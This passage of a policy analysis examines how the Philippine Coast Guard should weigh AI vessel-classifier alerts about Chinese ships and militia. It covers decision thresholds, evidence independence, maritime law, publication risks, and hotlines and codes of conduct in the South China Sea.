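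On May 3, 2026, the coast guard used the same system to find four Chinese research ships, two near the Batanes islands, one west of Luzon and one northwest of Palawan. Manila Bulletin's *PCG mobilizes assets to drive away 4 Chinese research vessels* (2026) reports that Gavan ordered planes and ships to "challenge and drive away" all four. This time the coast guard judged what the ships were doing before challenging them. Lopez (2026), writing for Bloomberg, quotes the statement announcing the deployment, in which the coast guard said it "has determined" that the ships were conducting illegal research. The Manila Times' *PCG aircraft, vessels to challenge Chinese research ships* (2026) gives part of the reasoning, that the ships' advanced equipment suggested they were surveying. But a research ship carries the same equipment when it is only passing through, so the equipment alone doesn't show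 that it is surveying.

The Chinese embassy replied that one of the four, the *Jia Geng*, was in normal transit through the Bashi Channel, between Taiwan and the Philippines, to work further east, and that the other three were operating in waters under Chinese jurisdiction. The dispute over those three was about who controls the waters, which sensors can't settle. A few more hours of tracking might have helped resolve the dispute over what the *Jia Geng* was doing, because a ship in transit usually holds a steady course, while a survey ship tends to stop or run back and forth in parallel lines.

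Better evidence against one of the four arrived three days later. A plane found the *Xiang Yang Hong 33* launching a small boat near Rozul Reef, off Palawan, with a Chinese cutter and 13 militia vessels close by, according to the Inquirer's *West PH Sea* (2026). Manila Bulletin's *PCG aircraft challenges Chinese research ship near Pag-asa cays* (2026) reports that another flight found the same ship on May 17 near the cays beside Thitu Island, where Chinese personnel had landed. If the coast guard had waited until May 6 to accuse the ships, it would have lost three days of publicity but could have made a much stronger accusation against at least one of them.

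### Responses in order of risk

A coast guard that receives an alert can do several things short of confronting the vessel. The table lists them roughly from the safest to the hardest to undo.

| Response | What it can reveal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | Whether the vessel moves on, stops or starts work | The vessel acts before anyone arrives |
| Order another image | Length, position, neighboring vessels | The image arrives late or shows nothing useful |
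| Fly past | Hull name, fishing gear, boats alongside | The other side challenges or intercepts the plane |
| Query by radio | Claimed identity and purpose | No answer, or an argument about who may ask |
| Approach by ship | Close photographs, the crew's behavior | A collision, or the arrival of more ships |
| Block | Very little that is new | A collision, water cannon, injuries or deaths |
| Publish | Sometimes a correction from outsiders | The government cannot easily take it back |

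Flying past a vessel and calling it by radio usually go together, because the plane brings the radio within range. Both carry risk. In February 2026, a Chinese naval vessel issued 28 radio challenges to a Philippine fisheries plane over Scarborough Shoal, according to the Inquirer's *China warship challenges PH patrol aircraft 28 times over Panatag* (2026).

An unanswered call is also weak evidence. The *Tan Suo Er Hao* ignored the Philippine plane in December 2025, when it was sailing east, and again in November 2026, when it stayed for days. Answering could look like accepting Manila's authority, so a Chinese crew has a reason to stay silent whatever the ship is doing.

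Risk rises most when a ship moves from observing a vessel to approaching it. When the *Teresa Magbanua* closed in on the survey ship *Jia Hai Ke 7* off Batanes on October 1, 2026, it was within 100 yards by 7:55 a.m. and lowered an inflatable boat that circled the ship. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) recounts in *情蒐海纜？菲海防艦巴丹外海驅離中國科考船 中海警介入掩護對峙中* that a Chinese cutter arrived and that the standoff was still going on at 11 a.m. The approach may have disrupted the survey, as the coast guard said it did, according to AsiaOne's *Philippines sends largest ship, aircraft to drive away Chinese vessel* (2026), but it also brought a third ship into the encounter.

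The coast guard handled cutter 4305 more gradually on May 19, 2026. The Canadian system showed the cutter inside the Philippine EEZ, west of Zambales. A plane then confirmed its identity by sight, about 50 nautical miles offshore, and called it by radio. A patrol ship, the *Cape San Agustin*, repeated the calls throughout the day. The cutter answered once in the morning and then stopped responding, the Inquirer's *PCG challenges unauthorized Chinese vessel off Zambales coast* (2026) reports. No collision or use of water cannon was reported.

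### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a program flags a boat as militia, and *p* is the probability that the alert is right. Acting on a wrong alert costs C_false, and failing to act on a correct one costs C_miss. An officer who acts faces an average loss of (1 − p) × C_false, while an officer who holds back faces an average loss of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

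which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wasted flight does 1 unit of harm and missing a militia boat does 4, the threshold for sending a flight is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Blocking a boat's path by mistake could injure a fishing crew and bring a foreign coast guard to the scene. If that mistake does 20 units of harm and failing to block a militia boat does 5, the threshold for blocking is 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%. The choice of unit does not matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms.

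Off a fishing port, where fishing boats greatly outnumber militia boats, about 32% of alerts from the hypothetical militia-detection program described earlier are correct. That rate is high enough to justify a surveillance flight but far too low to justify blocking a boat.

| Response and probability | Average loss from acting | Average loss from holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight at 32% | 0.68 × 1 = 0.68 | 0.32 × 4 = 1.28 | Fly |
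| Blocking at 32% | 0.68 × 20 = 13.6 | 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 | Do not block |
| Blocking at 90% | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 | Block |

One way to misuse this formula is to plug in the probability of the wrong event. Before blocking a boat, a captain needs the probability that it will obstruct a supply run, not the probability that it belongs to the militia. A boat that is 90% likely to be militia can be far less likely to obstruct, because on an average day fewer than one militia boat in 200 takes part in any reported incident. The probability of obstruction depends much more on the boat's course and speed in the last half hour than on who pays its owner.

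The other mistake is to set C_miss equal to all the harm a militia boat could do, when it is only the harm that acting would have prevented. If blocking a real militia boat would bring three cutters to its aid and leave the supply run no better off, C_miss is zero, the threshold is 100% and no amount of certainty justifies blocking. This is why identification alone settled so little on December 5, 2026, when the *Teresa Magbanua* sailed up to the *Tan Suo Er Hao* and met a water cannon. Manila still had to judge whether a close approach would do more good than another week of flights and protests, which a classifier can't help with.

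### Who should set the costs

The values above for the harm of each error are illustrative, and nobody has measured real ones. Officials can still use the formula in reverse, to find how much worse one error must be than the other for action to make sense. If there is a 32% chance that a vessel is militia, a flight makes sense if missing a militia boat is a little more than twice as bad as wasting a trip, which most commanders would probably accept. At 90%, blocking makes sense unless wrongly blocking a fishing boat is more than nine times as bad as letting a militia boat through. Since a blocked banca can capsize and drown its crew, I think many governments would consider wrongful blocking at least that bad, which would make the 80% threshold too low for them.

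The coast guard's leaders should decide in advance how to weigh false alarms against missed detections, together with the foreign ministry, which has to deal with the protests, and the fisheries bureau, which answers to the crews who would suffer from the errors. The decision should not fall to the watch officer on duty or to the software company, although any default alarm setting the company ships already implies some weighting. A minister ought to sign off on blocking a vessel, because a death could bring the US–Philippine defense treaty into play.

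Ang and Chong argue in their RSIS commentary that agencies need defined procedures for investigation and escalation that specify who acts. They also describe slow decisions as the region's emerging weakness, since the chance to respond can pass before agencies have coordinated. Setting thresholds in advance helps with both. The officer only has to compare a number with a limit and can use the time saved to check the vessel again.

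### Evidence that counts and evidence that repeats

A flight is worth sending at 32% mainly because of what it might find. Take 140 flagged boats off a fishing port, of which 45 are militia and 95 are fishing boats. Suppose the plane finds one of them tied up in a row with others, its fishing gear stowed, and suppose that 95% of the flagged militia boats would look like that but only 5% of the flagged fishing boats. The sighting is then 19 times likelier if the boat is militia (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives the new odds:

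(45 : 95) × 19 = 855 : 95 = 9 : 1

Odds of nine to one equal a probability of 90%. If the plane finds anything else, such as a lone boat with its nets out, the probability falls to about 2% and the coast guard can drop the matter. The ratio of 19 is invented, and a real one would have to come from photographs of boats whose status was already known from other evidence.

Instead of sending a plane, the officer could buy a second classification program that analyzes the same AIS data. If it also classifies the boat as militia, that adds little evidence, because the second program will usually misclassify the tracks that the first one misclassified. If it flags 98% of the militia boats and 93% of the fishing boats that the first program flagged, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, and the probability that the boat is militia rises from 32% to 33%.

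The danger is that an officer will treat the second program's alert as independent evidence. Suppose the second program, run on all traffic, also catches 90% of militia boats and wrongly flags 10% of fishing boats. An officer who multiplied the odds by 90 / 10 = 9 would get a probability of 81%, just over the illustrative threshold for blocking, without having learned anything new about the boat.

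A CSIS study of fishing boats near Taiwan describes AIS tracks, military drill zones and Global Fishing Watch's map of fishing effort as independent sources, and says that combining them makes misclassification less likely. But Global Fishing Watch also derives fishing effort from AIS, so the tracks and the map are not independent. Where receivers pick up few boats, the map shows little fishing, and a crew working there would look as if it were avoiding the fishing grounds. The drill zones don't come from AIS, but they show only where the exercises were.

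Sightings can lose their independence too, because a flight crew that expects a militia boat may mistake another boat for one. Operators overlook gauges that contradict a computer's diagnosis for the same reason. It would help if the crew noted the boat's length, its gear and any vessels nearby before anyone told them how the program had classified it.

Some good checks take very little effort. When the *Tan Suo Er Hao* came back in November 2026, the Philippine foreign ministry confirmed that it had received no application for research by the ship, Reuters reported. Any research would therefore lack consent, but this doesn't show that the ship was doing research, since a ship passing through would not have applied either. The length of its stay is better evidence that it was not just passing through. By December 5 the ship had been in the EEZ for nine days, according to Manila's account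 in Reuters' *China says it used water cannon against Philippine vessel* (2026), while a ship making 10 knots can cross 200 nautical miles in 20 hours. China's coast guard itself said that the ship was surveying.

### What maritime law allows

UNCLOS makes some responses unlawful however good the evidence is. In a coastal state's EEZ, foreign ships have freedom of navigation, which includes stopping and drifting, but they need that state's consent to do marine research.

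In September 2026, the Philippine Coast Guard argued that the *Jia Hai Ke 7* was holding its position instead of keeping the steady course that innocent passage would involve, AsiaOne reported. Innocent passage is the rule for the territorial sea, though, and the ship was well outside it, about 38 nautical miles from the nearest island. Loitering at that distance is evidence of surveying, but not an offense in itself. Likewise, the cutter 4305 did not need a reason to drift 48 nautical miles off Zambales, although Manila could object if the cutter tried to enforce Chinese law there.

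What a coast guard may do next depends on the type of vessel:

- **A fishing boat suspected of fishing illegally in the EEZ.** Officers of the coastal state may board, inspect and arrest it. They must release the boat and crew promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond, and normally may not imprison the crew.
- **A boat that appears to have no nationality.** A warship or an authorized government ship may board it to check. Switching off AIS does not make a boat stateless, but having no name, flag or papers may be good grounds for suspicion.
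- **A warship or a government ship on non-commercial service.** Other states may not board or arrest it. They can call it by radio, follow it, photograph it and protest, and they can require a warship to leave their territorial sea if it ignores their rules there.

The *Tan Suo Er Hao* belongs in the last group if it is used only for government service, which seems likely because the Chinese Academy of Sciences operates it. Manila therefore probably never had the option of boarding it.

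Proving that a militia trawler was on a state mission could weaken the legal case for boarding it, because a boat that a government operates purely for its own non-commercial purposes is immune, while an ordinary trawler caught fishing illegally can be boarded. Beijing can hardly claim that immunity while it insists that the boats are just fishing, so the ambiguity deprives China of some legal protection. But a trawler can't legally be boarded merely for sitting at anchor in the EEZ with its transponder off, whatever a program labels it.

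Blocking a vessel is legally risky in any case, because coast guards must also follow the rules for preventing collisions. The 2016 South China Sea tribunal faulted Chinese ships for obstructing Philippine ones, and a Philippine captain who cut across a trawler's bow would face the same objection.

### Recording alerts and measuring false alarms

A coast guard can estimate how often its program is wrong only if it records what happened after each alert. The record should contain at least:

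- the time of the alert and of the sensor data behind it;
- the version of the program and the alarm setting in use;
- a separate score for each claim, such as "trawler" and "militia";
- the original AIS messages, before any cleaning;
- the officer's own judgment, if the officer made one before seeing the label;
- the response, who approved it and when;
- what a plane, ship or later image found, including "could not tell".

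The software's version number is easy to leave out of the record, but without it nobody can tell whether false alarms rose because conditions at sea changed or because the software was updated. A record of who approved a response matters for the inquiry after an accident. So does video, which Taiwan's coast guard did not have of the Kinmen chase.

Besides the alerts that look most suspicious, officers should check a few chosen at random and use only the random ones to estimate accuracy. Suspicious-looking alerts are right more often than the rest, so an estimate based on them would be too high. Checkers should also score each claim in an alert separately, because a photograph can confirm that a trawler was present but seldom shows whether it was militia. Counting unresolved cases as correct would overstate the program's accuracy.

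Suppose 32% of the program's militia alerts have been correct and the coast guard checks 50 random alerts a month. It should find about 16 correct ones, though the number will usually vary between 9 and 23 by chance. A sensible rule is to suspend the militia label when fewer than 10 of the 50 are correct, because an alert no longer justifies a flight at the illustrative costs above when precision is below 20%. If precision is still 32%, this rule would lead to a mistaken suspension in only about 2% of months. If precision has fallen to 16%, the rule would catch the drop in roughly seven months out of ten.

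Fifty checks a month is a lot for a small air wing, but one flight can check many boats where they gather. The flight on May 6, 2026 passed 41 anchored militia vessels at two places. Off a fishing port, where the boats are spread out, many of the checks would have to rely on satellite images.

Some events should trigger a suspension without waiting for the monthly figure, including a software update that nobody has tested locally, the loss of a satellite, a move to new waters, or a sudden flood of alerts, which could mean that someone is broadcasting signals for ships that don't exist. The suspension should cover only the militia label, and only in the waters concerned. The operator would still see "trawler, 52 meters, no AIS", but would need to know that the label was suspended, so as not to take its absence as a sign that a vessel isn't militia. A coast guard that relies on a foreign government's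 system, as the Philippines does, cannot retune the model, but it can still keep this record and stop acting on one kind of alert.

### Whether to publish

The Philippines publicizes Chinese activity as a matter of policy. According to Manila Bulletin's *PCG, AFP shifting to new defense strategies, tech upgrades* (2026), armed forces spokesperson Roy Vincent Trinidad says China follows each hostile act with statements blaming the Philippines, and the armed forces run a "transparency initiative" in response. The Inquirer's *PCG dismisses China's 'stunt' claim, probes Pag-asa incursion* (2026) reports that when China's embassy dismissed the patrols as a stunt, the Philippine coast guard replied that Chinese harassment drives the tension, "not our transparent patrols".

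Manila could not keep an incident quiet by staying silent, because China can publish its own account. Its coast guard did so on the evening of the December 5 water cannon incident, accusing the Philippine ship of ignoring repeated warnings (Global Times, *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel*, 2026). Manila's publicity also helped it win support, and the US ambassador called on China to stop unauthorized research in the Philippine EEZ, ABC News reported. But publicity has not kept Chinese research ships away. Reuters reports that the *Tan Suo Er Hao* was in northern Philippine waters in May and December 2025 and in April 2026, before its return in November. Nobody knows how often it would have come without the publicity.

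CSIS goes further, proposing that the United States publish a rolling blacklist of repeat offenders among suspected gray-zone vessels, name the companies that own or insure them, and impose sanctions. A public dashboard would show flagged vessels within 24 hours. CSIS argues that this would make gray-zone operations more expensive and harder to deny, and compares the plan to the American release of intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine. General Atomics, whose software CSIS used for the analysis, funded the report and has an interest in more monitoring of this kind.

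The Philippine experience is poor support for the blacklist because the risks of error are very different. Manila mostly publishes photographs of cutters and research ships with names or numbers on the hull. Its errors are usually about what a ship was doing, as may have happened with the *Jia Geng*, and they harm a government that can respond publicly. A blacklist would name fishing boats based on AIS patterns. A wrongly listed owner could lose insurance, buyers and access to ports, and would struggle to prove that the boat had never worked for the state.

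If wrongly naming a fishing boat is ten times as bad as leaving a militia boat unnamed, publication requires a probability above 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%, that the boat is militia. Even the boat that the plane found tied up in a row, at 90%, falls just short.

Limiting the blacklist to repeatedly flagged vessels would be only a weak safeguard against errors. A crew that works a fishing ground missing from the map will trip the same rule every month, so twelve flags in a year may all come from one mistake. If the list identified vessels by MMSI, the identity number a vessel broadcasts, a militia crew could also get an innocent boat blacklisted by broadcasting that boat's number.

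As safeguards, CSIS would have its analysts check suspects against satellite images or aerial patrols, and the US Treasury would investigate ownership. Those checks take longer than the 24 hours allowed for the dashboard, so the public would often see the accusation before the evidence. A safer version would publish only what someone has observed, such as a photograph of the hull with a time and position, and leave out the word "militia" until a source independent of AIS supports it. Entries should expire unless there is new evidence, and owners need a way to appeal.

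## Agreements to prevent misunderstanding at sea

A coast guard will make fewer mistakes if it sets its thresholds carefully and records its alerts, but the captain of a foreign cutter it meets will not know about either. Captains on opposite sides know what to expect from each other only if their governments have agreed on it. Analysts call agreements meant to keep rivals from misreading each other confidence-building measures. They include advance notice of movements, hotlines and common rules for encounters.

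### Rules for ships that meet

| Rules | Vessels covered | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision regulations (1972) | All vessels | Yes |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Mainly the two navies' ships and aircraft | Yes |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Ships and aircraft of Pacific navies | No |
| ASEAN–China declaration (2002) | Any vessel acting for the states that signed | No |

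Under the collision regulations, a ship's duties hardly depend on the types of ships involved. When two motor vessels are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right must give way, whether the other is a cutter, a tanker or a militia trawler. A captain who has mislabeled the other vessel must still make the same maneuver. The main exception is a boat whose fishing nets or lines restrict its movement. It has priority over an ordinary motor vessel, and by day it hoists two cones, point to point, to show that it is fishing. A militia trawler that hoists the cones while its nets are on deck isn't entitled to that priority.

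Governments rarely punish a breach, and a hostile captain can exploit the rules. In August 2025, the Chinese destroyer *Guilin* cut across the path of the *Suluan* from the right, the side from which a ship normally has priority, although the rules also oblige both ships to do what they can to avoid a collision. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy captain, writes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security, that Chinese warships have broken the rules several times by passing dangerously close to American ones, despite a 2014 memorandum between the two governments that should have ruled this out.

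The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet governments had been negotiating since 1967, is the usual model for more ambitious agreements. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), another CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre describe its main parts: limits on dangerous maneuvers and harassment, ways of announcing the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and regular consultations.

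Shugart credits the agreement with making collisions between the two navies fewer and milder, but Soviet warships were still shouldering American ones aside in the 1980s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz judges that it only mildly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. In the best-known breach, in February 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow counted as its own territorial sea. The agreement covered the high seas and was weakest where the two sides disagreed about whose waters they were in, a kind of disagreement that is normal in the South China Sea.

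In 2014, Pacific navies, including those of China, Japan, Malaysia and the Philippines, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a handbook for naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, a Reuters story, describes a draft with a list of English phrases and instructions for firing green, yellow and red flares. Le Mière (2014), then a naval specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, recounts that the region's navies had discussed the code since 2000 and that China alone rejected it in 2012 because the word "code" suggested a binding agreement. China accepted it two years later as an explicitly voluntary text.

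The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) leaves out most of the vessels that clash in the South China Sea. The U.S. Pacific Fleet describes it as procedures for naval ships and aircraft, so it does not apply to the China Coast Guard, the Philippine Coast Guard or the militia. Militia crews have no duty to know its phrases. Le Mière adds that the code is for encounters beyond territorial waters. On that reading it would not apply close to Scarborough Shoal, where China and the Philippines both claim a territorial sea. Taiwan does not belong to the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, which adopted the code.

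Nobody has written an equivalent agreement for coast guards, partly because of bureaucracy. Observers quoted in IMOA's 2016 report *Coastguard vessels in South China Sea need code of conduct* pointed out that coast guards often answer to several government agencies, and that China was still centralizing its own. They also blamed the rival claims. A navy can exchange signals with a foreign warship without conceding anything, but a coast guard's job is to enforce its country's law, so agreeing on a common procedure for two coast guards in the same water comes close to admitting that both are allowed to be there.

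Agreements that list categories of vessel also become outdated. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that the fighter's behavior would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew. The agreement might not have stopped the pilot even if it had covered drones. But its negotiators were thinking of crewed aircraft, just as the naval officers who wrote CUES were thinking of navies, and the craft that now cause trouble are the ones these agreements leave out.

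The 2002 declaration between China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is much broader. It covers whatever the signatories do in the South China Sea, which would include sending coast guards and militia. Its central promise, quoted in *ASEAN, China reaffirm 2002 South China Sea pact* (Galaura, 2026), is to exercise self-restraint in activities that would "complicate or escalate disputes". The signatories also promised not to settle uninhabited features.

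The loose wording has made it hard to prove a breach. China built its artificial islands on reefs it already occupied, which is hard to reconcile with self-restraint but does not clearly violate the promise about uninhabited features. The floating platform that appeared inside Scarborough Shoal in May 2026 would have been a clearer test if it had stayed and people had lived on it. A promise of self-restraint also does not help a captain decide whether to approach an anchored trawler.

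### The hotlines

The Philippines and China have set up several hotlines so that a duty officer can ask, for example, whether a silent trawler belongs to the other side's government.

A 2016 memorandum from Rodrigo Duterte's presidency created a hotline between the Philippine and Chinese coast guards. According to the Inquirer, officials were again discussing a hotline and a communication protocol in January 2020, which suggests that the first arrangement had not settled much. The hotline was defunct by August 2023, and Jay Tarriela, the Philippine Coast Guard spokesperson, said the Philippines had not gained anything from it (CNN Philippines, *Hotline between PH, China coast guards now defunct*, 2023).

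The Philippine and Chinese foreign ministries got their own hotline after President Marcos met Xi Jinping in January 2023. It failed on August 5 that year, when Chinese vessels blocked a supply mission to the *Sierra Madre* and used water cannon. Rappler's *China didn’t pick up phone during water cannon incident* (2023) quotes Manila's protest that its foreign ministry could not reach its counterpart "for several hours while the incident was occurring". A Philippine official quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Chinese officials didn't answer call from PH counterparts during cannon attack* said China answered only after the incident was over.

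Many encounters do not last several hours. Two Chinese government vessels that approached Taiping Island in June 2026 left 78 minutes after Taiwan's coast guard detected them.

The hotline did work on December 10, 2023, during another supply mission. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the DFA Spokesperson* (2023) records that Manila used it to lodge a protest while the mission was under way. That is a legitimate use, but an embassy can deliver a protest just as well, and the advantage of a hotline is that the person who answers can call a ship.

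The two governments then tried to repair the system:

- **January 2024.** They agreed to improve communication between their foreign ministries and between their coast guards, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Press statement on the 8th PH-China Bilateral Consultation Mechanism*.
- **July 2024.** They signed an arrangement that included a channel for the two presidents, which ABC News' *New hotline Chinese and Philippine presidents can use to stop clashes* describes. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH, China convene 9th Bilateral Consultation Mechanism on the South China Sea* adds that they still had to discuss how to make it operational.
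- **September 2024.** Hotlines were still on the agenda, as the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines, China hold Bilateral Consultation Mechanism on the South China Sea* (2024) shows.
- **March 2026.** The same forum met for the first time since January 2025, according to Interaksyon's *Manila, Beijing resume talks on South China Sea, energy security* (2026). The two sides agreed to keep pursuing measures that included coast guard communication (Inquirer's *PH, China ‘reset’ talks on sea tensions, oil* has the statement). A Philippine diplomat told GMA News (2026) that Manila was waiting for China's comments and would then share them with its coast guard.

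The presidents therefore had a direct line before the coast guards had a working replacement for theirs. The coast guards' line is more useful for correcting a mistaken label, because officials will not call a president to ask who owns a trawler, and the ships have usually met by the time a dispute reaches that level.

In October 2026, Philippine Defense Secretary Gilberto Teodoro said that he had suspended communication between the Philippine and Chinese militaries nearly three years earlier. *Sanctioned but defiant* (Robles, 2026) reports that Beijing had blacklisted Teodoro and that he considered talks with China "not possible". *AFP, suportado ang pagsususpinde ng DND sa military communications sa China* (Grayda, 2026) reports that the Philippine armed forces backed the suspension. Their spokesperson accused China of using direct communication as a "smokescreen" and said that its messages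 had not matched its actions at sea.

Li (2026), in *Philippine military backs suspension of direct communication with China*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the Chinese embassy's reply that the suspension "narrows the space for crisis management". The embassy has a point, although its own government did not answer the phone in 2023. Shugart describes Beijing similarly treating military contact with Washington as a reward for good behavior, even though such contact is most useful when relations are bad. American officials complain about this practice in China, and Manila has now adopted it.

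Diplomatic contact between the Philippines and China has continued. Their foreign ministers spoke at length on November 3, 2026, and each ministry published its own account (AsiaOne, *Philippines, China pledge to maintain dialogue despite tensions*, 2026). A month later, a Chinese cutter used its water cannon against the *Teresa Magbanua*.

### The code of conduct

ASEAN and China have spent years negotiating a code of conduct that would build on their 2002 declaration. The Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, hoped to finish the code by the end of that year but did not. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, reports that after nine rounds of talks the parties had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the paragraphs by November 15, up from 77% the day before.

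That figure makes the talks look further along than they were. Philippine Foreign Secretary Ma. Theresa Lazaro listed four major outstanding issues, and negotiators had settled one, the code's relationship to the 2002 declaration. They had not agreed whether the code would be legally binding or which waters it would cover. The value of the code's other paragraphs depends mostly on those two questions. For example, a detailed rule about safe distances would do little for a crew at Scarborough Shoal if the code did not apply there.

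Lazaro estimated that the talks needed another five or six months, which would extend them to April or May 2027, under Singapore's chairmanship. CNA's *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude* (2026) also gives 2027 as the new target. Marcos said the parties have a "tacit agreement" to follow the 2002 declaration until then.

Not everyone wants the code soon. Aries Arugay, a political scientist at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, warned in Cepeda's article that a weak code could constrain the Philippines and other claimants without restraining China. This worry is serious because a country that obeys a vague rule is at a disadvantage to one that interprets it loosely. In *Manila’s push for a new rulebook in the South China Sea*, a commentary for the International Crisis Group, Grossman (2026) doubts that the effort will succeed and sees Manila turning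 to other ways to defend its interests.

Some proposals would work outside the code. *From the COC to a Code of Conduct for Maritime Engagement*, published by the Vietnamese research site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, suggests a parallel instrument for all maritime encounters, by all parties, in all Southeast Asian waters. This would remove the dispute over geographical scope and bring in coast guards. Pacific Forum (2024) sees promise in the ASEAN Coast Guard Forum, an Indonesian initiative that met for the third time in Davao City in 2024. Southeast Asian coast guards could agree on signals and phrases there without waiting for diplomats, but they could not bind China's coast guard.

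### Proposals for AI and uncrewed vessels

Research on military AI has produced several more proposals. Their authors were thinking mainly of drones and autonomous weapons.

Horowitz and Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules of the road for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through their militaries when something went wrong, and perhaps keep a hotline open for incidents in progress. Horowitz and Scharre want to address the problem that outside observers cannot tell whether a drone swerved because of an order, a programmed response or a fault.

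They argue that the rules should concern behavior, because a foreign crew can see what a drone does even if it cannot see the code. This avoids the objection that no government will let a rival inspect its software. Ideally, a state would also harm itself by breaking the rules. Horowitz restated the proposal in 2026 but cautioned that it would work best in peacetime, that a system's degree of autonomy would always be uncertain, and that the information governments exchanged might help a rival build better systems.

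Shugart's CNAS study is more specific. It recommends three steps, each building on the last:

1. The United States, ideally with allies that have signed CUES, declares that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed ships and aircraft. It reserves the right to suspend this at any time.
2. Washington and Beijing make small changes to their existing agreements so that these cover uncrewed vessels.
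3. They negotiate further measures, such as radio frequencies on which crewed ships can contact uncrewed ones, and a promise not to blind the sensors that drones use to avoid collisions.

Shugart also sorts possible promises by whether the other side can check them. It can check a vessel's position, movement and markings, and can compare its AIS broadcasts with other sensors. He lists whether a vessel is operated by a state or by a company working for one as something the other side cannot check. He was writing about drones, such as the Saildrones that a contractor ran for the US Navy, but the point applies equally to militia trawlers.

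Governments have adopted only one of these measures, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department published in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, according to Horowitz. They commit, among other things, to testing military AI properly and training its users to avoid automation bias. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) works at an earlier stage, mapping the risks of military AI, including miscalculation and escalation, so that governments can choose measures to address them. It therefore offers no single mechanism to compare with the others.

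| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Can the other side see a breach? | What each side gives up | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Armed forces that deploy autonomous systems | Yes for behavior, no for software | Some secrecy about deployments | Mistaking a malfunction for an attack |
| Shugart's measures | Uncrewed ships and aircraft, mainly American and Chinese | Mostly | Freedom to jam or blind drones | Collisions with drones and misread maneuvers |
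| Political declaration | Armed forces of states that endorse it | Rarely, since testing and training happen indoors | Very little | Blind trust in poorly tested software |

Like CUES, all three are written for armed forces, so they may not cover a classifier in a coast guard operations room, even if a ship enters a confrontation because of the classifier's label.

### Extending the proposals to vessel classification

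Four measures could apply this reasoning to software that classifies ships. They are inferences from the work above, and neither Shugart nor Horowitz and Scharre proposed them.

#### Query before interception

Under such an agreement, a cutter's crew would radio a vessel before blocking or boarding it, using a set channel and agreed phrases in agreed languages. The crew would also ask the other coast guard whether the vessel was on government service, then wait a fixed time, say ten minutes, unless someone was in danger.

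The value of a query depends on how many innocent crews answer it. In the earlier example, 45 of the 140 flagged boats off a fishing port are militia and 95 are fishing boats. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of militia crews answer a query. If only half the fishing crews answer, because the rest don't understand the query or don't trust it, 27 militia boats and about 47 fishing boats stay silent. Silence then raises the chance that a boat is militia only from 32% to 36%. If an agreed procedure got 80% of fishing crews to answer, only 19 fishing boats would stay silent, and the chance that a silent boat is militia would rise to 27 / (27 + 19), or 59%. A boat that answered would have a 19% chance of being militia, slightly below the illustrative threshold for sending a plane.

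Militia crews could also learn to answer hails, and a reply would then not prove who they were. But if a boat told a Philippine cutter it was fishing and blocked a supply run an hour later, a recording of the reply would make it harder for the crew to present themselves as victims.

The harder problem is that a reply could look like accepting the caller's authority. An agreement would have to state that neither asking nor answering affects anyone's claim. China and the Philippines used such language in July 2024, when they agreed to lower tensions at Second Thomas Shoal "without prejudice to their respective positions".

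#### Joint review of false alarms

The regular consultations under the 1972 agreement let naval officers raise incidents privately. Two coast guards could do the same with mistaken interceptions. Each side would bring cases in which the other had chased, blocked or boarded the wrong vessel, and give the time, place and outcome of each.

A joint review of classification errors would not require the governments to discuss their software, and they probably shouldn't, since describing what fooled a classifier would show others how to fool it again. Fishermen would benefit most, since they have no hotline of their own. The Joint Coast Guard Committee, which the Philippines and China discussed reviving in July 2024, would be an obvious place for the review. Neither side could check whether the other was being candid, so the review would catch only the errors that the victim's own government knew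 about.

#### Shared vessel registers

Each government would give the other a list of its coast guard and research ships, with their hull numbers and MMSIs, and a list of the fishing boats it licenses for disputed waters. These lists would settle many simple questions of identity. Guangdong already publishes some of its Spratly licenses, so China could conceivably agree to share such lists.

A vessel register would fail to distinguish militia trawlers from fishing boats. Beijing would list its militia trawlers as fishing boats, and because outsiders cannot check whom a vessel serves, the register would give each trawler an official document supporting that label. A crew could also broadcast the MMSI of a listed fishing boat to pass as that boat.

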